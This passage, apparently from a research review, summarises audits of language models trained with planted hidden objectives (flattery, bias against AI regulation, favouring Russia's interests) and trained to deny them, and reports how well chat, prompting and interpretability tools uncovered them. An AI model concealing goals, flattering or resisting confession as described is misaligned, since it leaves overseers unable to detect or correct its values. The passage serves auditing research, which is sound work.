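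*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of a Mistral model and a Qwen model in which researchers had planted three hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and advocating an outdated theory of planetary motion. The researchers broke the activations into separate features and ranked these by how much more active they were when a model displayed an objective than in control conversations. Some of the top features were plainly about the planted objective. Suppressing such features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, so the behaviour depended on them. But the ranking relied on conversations in which the objective was already visible in the replies.

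Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator that hadn't been told the behaviour questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses about what it was.

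With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the model's internals helped less, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse on average with these tools.

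Internal tools did help in some cases. One group of models was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator using chat alone noticed this in 1 of 16 runs. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the investigator noticed it in 14. *Activation Oracles* (2025) had found that such models could retrieve hidden behaviour from networks unlike those they were trained on. The best prompting tools still did slightly better on the biased models, succeeding in 15 runs.

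No internal tool helped find models that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Several of these tools read activations from 50 general prompts, which probably did not trigger the behaviour. If so, a value that matters only in rare situations may be as hard to find in activations as in replies, unless the investigator thinks of the right situation.

Planted behaviours may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a flaw that emerged throughout training could be more spread out. Results also depend on what counts as success. *Distill to Detect* (2026) planted preferences for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, and counted an audit as successful only if it named the exact preference, so "the model likes animals" was a failure. For the flattering assistant, even naming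 the exact preference would not be enough, because the developers need to know whether flattery scores 4 or 7.

All these experiments planted something that already showed in the model's choices or replies. The hardest case is a value that does not yet show. To test it directly, researchers could use two copies of an assistant, one of which gives flattery slightly more weight, but not enough to change any choice in the training set. They would fit a probe to each copy's choices and use it to read how much that copy values flattering replies that were not among those choices. They would then make honesty less attractive until one copy began to flatter. The probe would pass if researchers could have predicted from its earlier readings which copy would do so.
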